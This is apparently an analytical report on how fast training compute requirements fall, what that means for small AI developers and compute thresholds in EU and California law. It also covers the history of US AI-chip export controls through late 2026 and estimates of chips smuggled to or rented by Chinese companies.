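The 60-fold figure is the weaker of the two results. Scher chose the weights himself, and the estimates for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold estimate starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with perhaps a tenth as much. Scher acknowledges that training methods did not become ten times more efficient in that week. When he left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold.

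Other problems affect the median too. Companies don't publish the compute used to train many of their best models, so the data may miss the first efficient model at a given level. Newer developers may also train specifically for the benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute to answer each question, which the training figure doesn't include. Still, a commenter who called the method unreliable predicted that the compute needed for one level would fall almost 13-fold over the next year. Both sides of that exchange thought threefold was too low an estimate for catching up.

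Distillation helps explain why catching up is so much faster than the experiments suggest. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A follower can ignore that compute because someone else has already trained the teacher, but it can't use distillation to reach an ability that no existing model has.

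Results from individual developers fit this explanation. Mertens and colleagues estimate that small developers would need 60 times as much training compute as Microsoft to get the same results. Some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency probably comes from OpenAI's larger training runs, because OpenAI's models wrote part of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4. Over the roughly two years of data, the compute needed to reach one fairly low test score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

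Distillation is therefore the strongest reason to doubt that small actors benefit less from progress. They can gain more from a large model that already exists, even though they may gain less from a new architecture. The savings shrink when the distilled model has to match the original across many kinds of work. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

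With open weights, a group only has to pay for running the model, and that is getting cheaper too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to late 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can compete to offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about threefold a year. Because this figure concerns running models, it doesn't confirm Ho's threefold estimate for training, though the two often appear together.

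### What the range means for a small actor

The waiting-time formula shows how much the disagreement matters. The table assumes an actor with 1% of the compute it needs and no new chips. The last two columns show what the same rates would do over three years to a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP, or 32,500 H100s for 90 days, today:

| Yearly saving | Basis | Wait | Compute needed in three years | H100s for 90 days |
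|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Patel and Han's small models | 9.8 years | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7,900 |
| 3-fold | The usual estimate | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 10^23 | 33 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years | 4.6 × 10^20 | less than 1 |

The wait is most sensitive to the rate when the rate is low. It is more than five years longer at a rate of 1.6 than at 3, but less than a year longer at 10 than at 60.

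A 60-fold annual gain is unlikely to last for three years. If it did, a single RTX 5090 gaming card could complete the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP run in about a month. At the other extreme, Tadepalli calculates that improvements that don't depend on scale add only about 9% a year. At that rate the actor would wait about 50 years, but 9% is too low for a follower because it largely leaves out better data and copying.

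The right rate also depends on what the leading developers do. If they never build a dangerous system, followers have no such system to copy, so estimates that leave out distillation are more relevant. A rate near threefold then seems reasonable, though the true figure could be well above or below that. Once a leading developer sells access to such a system, Scher's rates fit better. Restraint therefore delays followers much longer if it comes before anyone has built the system than if it comes after.

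Assuming a constant rate of progress is a simplification. Cloutier and colleagues describe progress as a series of jumps, in which one laboratory makes an important discovery and others reverse-engineer it. A laboratory that is behind could wait years for a big advance or get it within a month.

AI could also speed up the search for better methods. Tadepalli modelled whether AI systems that do research could make progress accelerate indefinitely, even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress did so in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this figure isn't the probability of it happening in reality, because the inputs are so uncertain. The most important unknown was how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

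On the other hand, a shortage of compute could slow the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may need large runs to learn which methods work well at scale. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

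### Compute thresholds in law

Laws that use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which models to regulate cover fewer models of a given capability as methods improve, because those models take less compute to train. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

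The European threshold already fails to sort models by ability. GPT-4, trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is above it, while DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher, is below it at 3.4 × 10^24. Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is well above California's threshold of 10^26. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 while staying under that threshold about 18 months after its release, around the start of 2027. If it falls tenfold a year, this would have been possible after about eight months.

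Distillation makes the problem worse. Under the AI Act's preamble, training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but that adds very little to the total. Generating the 4 billion tokens needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/30,000 of the European threshold.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states' governments objects within a few months. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users. California's procedure is slower. From the start of 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every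 year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

Whether a computing-power threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the largest training runs has to rise as those runs grow. If they keep growing fivefold a year, it would have to rise 125-fold in three years. A threshold meant to cover a fixed dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve, so one threshold can't serve both purposes. If methods improve threefold a year, the second threshold would have to fall to 1/27 of its starting level over the same three years.

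Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that lowering a threshold works only while regulators can find the clusters involved. If a dangerous model eventually needed only one consumer GPU, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

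## US chip export controls from 2022 to the end of 2026

US export controls also rely on thresholds, but most apply to chips rather than training runs. Since October 2022, the government has changed what it measures several times, usually after companies found a legal way to supply China with much of the computing power officials meant to withhold.

### October 2022: speed and links between chips

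The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and exports for use in supercomputers, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which amended them a year later.

A seller needed a licence to ship a chip to China only if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its standard data-centre chip, just met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 GB per second. Officials included link speed because a fast chip with slow links seemed much less useful for large training runs.

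The supercomputer control covered any machine in China able to perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. The volume limit was meant to define what counted as a single machine.

The controls also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, so the US government can restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan. In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to Macau.

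Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and then the H800 for China. The H800 matched the H100's 8-bit and 16-bit speed, so its TPP was more than three times the limit. But it needed no licence, because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions and Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links from 900 to 400 GB per second. Exchanging data between chips could take 2.25 times as long, but DeepSeek hid much of the delay when it trained V3 on H800s.

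### October 2023: total speed and density

A year later BIS stopped considering the links and controlled data-centre chips by TPP alone or by TPP combined with a new measure:

**performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres**

The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 15,800 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

Density matters because a limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A manufacturer could cut the H100 design into quarters, each with a TPP of about 3,950, and sell four legal chips instead of one illegal chip. Each quarter would have a quarter of the H100's speed and area, so its density would still be 19.4. To get below the density limit, a manufacturer has to use more silicon for the same amount of computing, which makes that computing more expensive.

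The strictest category covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covered weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS also required licences for exports to more than 40 other countries, and to companies based in China wherever they wanted to use the chips.

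The A800 and H800 were now illegal to sell to China without a licence. Within weeks, details emerged of three replacements:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 was the most important of these. The new limits had succeeded in restricting its use for training, because its arithmetic speed was only 15% of the H100's. The training run of 10^26 FLOP that takes 32,500 H100s would have taken about 217,000 H20s.

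The controls did not limit memory speed, which matters more when a model generates its answers. The H20 can read 4 TB per second from memory, and the H100 can read 3.35 TB. To generate one token from a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, a chip has to read all 70 GB, which takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. A server that answers many people at once uses each read for several answers and does more arithmetic per read, so the H20's advantage shrinks or disappears. Even so, the H20 was a good chip for running models, and Chinese companies could legally buy it.

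### 2025: worldwide quotas and the H20

The next problem was that Chinese companies could buy chips through intermediaries in third countries or rent them there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried an incentive. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, from the autumn of 2024, let trusted foreign data centres get approval in advance, so that sellers would not need a separate licence for each shipment.

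In January 2025 the departing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule put countries into tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, and countries under an American arms embargo could get almost nothing. Most other countries would each have had a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, though trusted companies could get more.

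The rule measured a country's whole stock in TPP because a quota on the number of chips would have let buyers choose the fastest ones. It also exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. A smuggler could have placed small orders through many front companies. The rule separately controlled the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

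Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration promised a replacement but left the old text in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this made it unclear which parts still applied.

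In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Officials cited the risk that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They did not publish a new threshold that a competitor could design around. Nvidia had built the H20 for the Chinese market alone, and it wrote off $4.5 billion.

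In July the government reversed its decision and said it would grant the licences. The next month Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

By then, Beijing was also restricting purchases, so US approval was no longer enough to sell a chip in China. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and in September it told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had adapted for China.

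### H200 sales and Nvidia's withdrawal

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much better chip than the H20. The BIS rule of January 2026 put this into effect by allowing officials to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 GB per second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, is also below both limits, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them both.

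The memory limit applied to the feature that had made the H20 attractive, but it was high enough to allow faster chips. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, and the MI325X has almost nine times that of the H20. BIS tried to contain the effect with conditions on each licence, including the cap on shipments to China at half of those to American customers.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips also took a detour through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why officials charged the money as an import duty.

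Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked H200s in January, but some sales went ahead later. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At roughly $25,000 a chip, that would be about 96,000 H200s, which together would have slightly more computing power than Huawei's Horinger campus is estimated to have.

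On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these products to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. The January rule still stands, so this was the company's decision, and it could apply for licences again.

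### The rule of November 2026 on rented chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent the same chip in another country. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this view in 2014.

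A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Unusually, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. The rule came amid an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China.

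The rule covers some rentals of computing power by requiring a licence for the hardware if the supplier knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier can't escape the rule by not asking.

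A large amount means more than 12 million TPP in total. In H100s, that is:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips**

Exceeding the limit takes far fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia's Rubin has a TPP of 140,000 at its 8-bit speed (17,500 × 8), so 86 of them exceed the limit, slightly more than one rack of 72. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, it did not need to update a list of chips every year.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing chips among several such buildings. The licence requirement covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them this way. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are normally exempt from US controls, but that exemption doesn't apply here, so building an American chip into a foreign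 server doesn't avoid the requirement.

Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about whether these earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever will use them. The rule describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

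This exemption makes it easier for an American cloud company than for a local one to build a data centre in Malaysia, but the American company still may not rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese customer, because the separate limit of 12 million TPP applies. In effect, the US government relies on American companies to know their customers and report honestly.

Another exception covers the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. Running these systems takes a lot of computing power but doesn't involve training a frontier model. The same chips can do both, so the exception works only if the operator can tell what the chips are being used for.

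The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model parameters. It replaces the limit on each country's stock with limits on particular customers and adds licences for five countries, leaving most of the world without a quota. Stan reports that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the details, but the rule applies in the meantime.

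### Controls on manufacturing and memory

Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones, so the October 2022 rule also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced processors and memory, and barred Americans from helping them. It defined an advanced factory by its products, such as processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, because the same machine can often make both old and new kinds of chip. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, since their companies make machines that American companies do not.

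The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on more chipmaking machines and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory control applied to stacks that can move more than 2 GB of data per second for each square millimetre of their area. Every kind of HBM then in production exceeded that limit. The control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20, which contains 96 GB of HBM, until the chip itself needed a licence.

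Chinese designers could also order processors from foreign factories through companies that hid the real customer. TSMC had unknowingly made processors for Huawei this way. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required factories to assume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance by having an approved packaging company confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The November 2026 rule leaves factories fewer ways to rebut this assumption.

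### Bills in Congress

Several bills would make the controls harder to relax by putting them into law, which only Congress can repeal. BIS can reverse its own rules, as it did with the H20 and the Diffusion Rule.

The Remote Access Security Act would add controls on rented computing power to the main export law. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate has not voted on it. The November rule now imposes some of the same controls, but a later administration could withdraw it.

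The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar American companies from selling Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. These chips are newer than the H200, which officials could still license case by case. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach this bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching the three bills to it gives them a much better chance of passing than they would have alone.

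Another, the Chip Security Act, concerns tracking chips after sale. The third, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. It covers both older and newer ASML machines, including their servicing. China would keep its existing machines under a sales ban, but they need spare parts and maintenance, so a servicing ban could gradually reduce its factories' output.

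ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government says it should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised", and the trade minister travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it, according to China Money Network's *Dutch Minister Heads to Washington to Challenge China Chip Restrictions* (2026).

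Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the defence bill text that House leaders released on 8 December includes the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. Congress had not voted on it by 9 December, so none of the three acts was law.

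### Staying just below a limit

Companies can design chips to stay below any published threshold, as Nvidia did with the H800, H20, L20 and L2. It did the same with a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which had a TPP of about 5,285, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia disabled part of the chip and sold the result in China as the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of 4,707.

These products complied with the law, and most were worse than the originals, so the limits did reduce China's computing power. The size of the reduction depended on whether BIS had measured the right aspect of chip performance. DeepSeek could largely work around slower links between chips in software. Software couldn't make up for the H20's reduced arithmetic speed, though generating answers required little of it.

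The limit of 12 million TPP for rented chips encourages companies to structure rentals to stay below it instead of designing new chips. A Chinese developer that rents 750 H100s from one data centre stays below the limit. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in a little over four months. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then a year from now the same chips could train an equally good model in about six weeks. They would still need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

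The developer could also rent 750 chips in each of many data centres. It would need at least 44 data centres to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and probably more than 90 after accounting for the quality lost by training over slow links. BIS could argue that data centres working on one model are linked, but each operator might know only about its own 750 chips. Operators would need to know what a customer rents elsewhere, and the rule's definition of linked data centres gives them no way to find out.

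Lawyers' summaries also differ on how the limit applies to several customers. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering computing power for "companies" based in the listed countries, while Wiley refers to "an entity". A data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each if the limit applies to each customer separately, but only one of them if it applies to all customers together.

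BIS could make its limits harder to design around by deciding case by case, as it did when it stopped H20 sales by letter, because companies wouldn't know the limits in advance. But that uncertainty also keeps companies from planning production, and officials can change their minds under pressure from a company or a foreign government, as they did when they reversed the H20 decision three months later.

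How quickly BIS revises a limit also matters. It took a year to close the gap that allowed sales of the H800, 18 months to restrict the H20, and four years to restrict large rentals abroad. Each new rule applied to future sales and services, while Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought.

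## How much computing power gets past the export controls

Restricted chips reach Chinese developers in two ways. Smugglers bring some into China in violation of American law, and cloud companies outside China rent out others, which was generally lawful until November 2026. Nobody publishes a count of either, so researchers estimate both.

### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain outside China and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI counted chips at both points.

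One estimate, made from the export side, adds up the 2024 and 2025 cases that appeared in indictments and press investigations, and reaches the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100 chips. That total could be too high, because courts have tested few of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. It could also be too low, because it leaves out undetected cases.

Epoch AI estimated sales in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers in July 2024. Many had a few dozen chips to sell, while some dealers who spoke to the New York Times described orders for hundreds or thousands. For example, if 75 dealers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of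 smuggled chips go through such dealers, so the total smuggled would be about 183,000 a year.

Hardly any of these inputs is known precisely. Epoch AI therefore gave each one a range of plausible values, drew a value at random from every range, worked out the total and repeated this many times. The results for smuggling through the end of 2025 are:

| Count | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
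| Chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median estimate is that about a third of China's computing power, not counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, is smuggled. That amounts to 3% of the world's computing power. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

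The combined range is narrower than the other two because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of draws, which cancels some of the extremes. This is valid only if the errors in the two counts are independent. But the counts share several cases and rely on much of the same reporting, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Most of the uncertainty at the export end comes from one assumption, the share of smuggling that comes to light:

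**total smuggled = reported chips that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

If half of the 300,000 H100e in the reported cases reached China, and investigators and reporters detect 80% of smuggling, then about 190,000 H100e reached China in total. The total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, and 1.5 million at 10%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion, where studies put detection at about a quarter, and corporate fraud, where they put it at about a third. It also notes that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments.

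### Other estimates and a check against trade data

Earlier estimates were lower, though well within Epoch AI's range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considers this data patchy and unreliable.

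ChinaTalk added its own estimate for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of 452,000 H100e. It raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single case, the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

The three estimates are close, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Trade statistics are a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An importer has less reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs than an exporter has to hide them from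 Malaysian customs. The missing $3.2 billion would be about 180,000 H100e at the price per unit of computing power that Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro case.

Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. The gap also covers only one route.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. If that means the power of whole data centres, at about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, it is enough for almost 1.1 million H100s. The total computing power would be greater if many of the chips are newer. The figure dates from December 2026, so it may include chips that arrived after Epoch AI's count ended.

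### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, they accuse him and two colleagues of diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, and of deceiving auditors about it.

The headline figure of $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that allegedly went to a front company. The March indictment alleges that most of them went on to China, but it explicitly places only $510 million worth there, from shipments in April and May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e, and at the same rate $510 million is about 29,000 H100e. Its model assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China.

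The size of the orders supports the allegation that the buyer was a front. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Bangkok firm OBON received the servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea establishes that there was a scheme, but not how many of the servers reached China. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Taiwan has indicted nine more people over forged export documents, reportedly including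 a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees (Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and its customers, an allegation that connects two cases that had previously looked separate.

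### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. According to Grunewald, Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

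Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found there. Its assurances are also less credible because Huang has admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026) reports that he acknowledged under oath on 1 December that some chips had been diverted to China, according to the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned him.

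No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The December indictment is the most serious accusation so far. According to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), prosecutors say Shao used his companies to hide who was ordering the servers, and that Megaspeed's customers included some with ties to the Chinese military. The indictment charges three individuals, not Megaspeed itself, and the charges are unproven.

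These two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips account for about 111,000 H100e. If Nvidia really found them all, the list's total falls from about 282,000 H100e to 171,000. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro servers, Epoch AI counted them twice. On the other hand, The Information, citing two people who know the executive suspected of spying, has reported that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Nobody has established how many of those chips were among Megaspeed's purchases.

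### The money for enforcement

BIS, which enforces the controls, had a total budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote in June 2025. About $55 million of that was for enforcing all export controls, not only those on chips. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three cases that journalists had described. The enforcement budget had also shrunk after adjusting for inflation, even though BIS had taken on new controls on Russia and AI chips since 2022.

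The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS in 2026, an increase of 64%. CNAS argues that better enforcement could pay for itself, because several of the 2024 cases could each have led to more than $200 million in penalties. It also proposes paying informants a share of the fines, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does.

More funding for investigators would raise the share of smuggling they detect. Known cases could therefore rise while smuggling falls, so a run of indictments like that of 2026 is a poor guide to whether smuggling is increasing.

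### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting may provide more computing power than smuggling. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States, but Carnegie thinks they prefer other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence at home. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is 37,500 H100e, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than 90 days if the chips are all in one place.

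Such deals were lawful as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. That can be hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records to investigate illicit trade, describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money, secured by Megaspeed's Malaysian business.

The best-known attempt to measure renting is by Cassia King. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount somewhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The range is so wide because its two ends measure different things. For the upper end, she started with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and removed what could not be for rent:

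| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that rent out no chips | 16 million |
| Without chips set aside for America's leading AI developers | 11 million |
| After sorting through the smaller buyers | 9 million |

The upper end, 9 million, counts everything available to rent, so China could be using all of it only if there were no other customers. The lower end counts only the deals that journalists and companies have disclosed. King considers a figure near 670,000 likely if those reports are accurate. ChinaTalk added an allowance for undisclosed deals and estimated about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Cloud companies could replace these estimates with a count, but King knows of none that publishes its rentals to China or reports them to the US government.

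Rented chips abroad seem useful for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the distance. The chips need fast links to each other but little contact with the engineers who started the run. Carnegie's account of Alibaba and ByteDance also suggests that chips rented abroad can be used for large runs.

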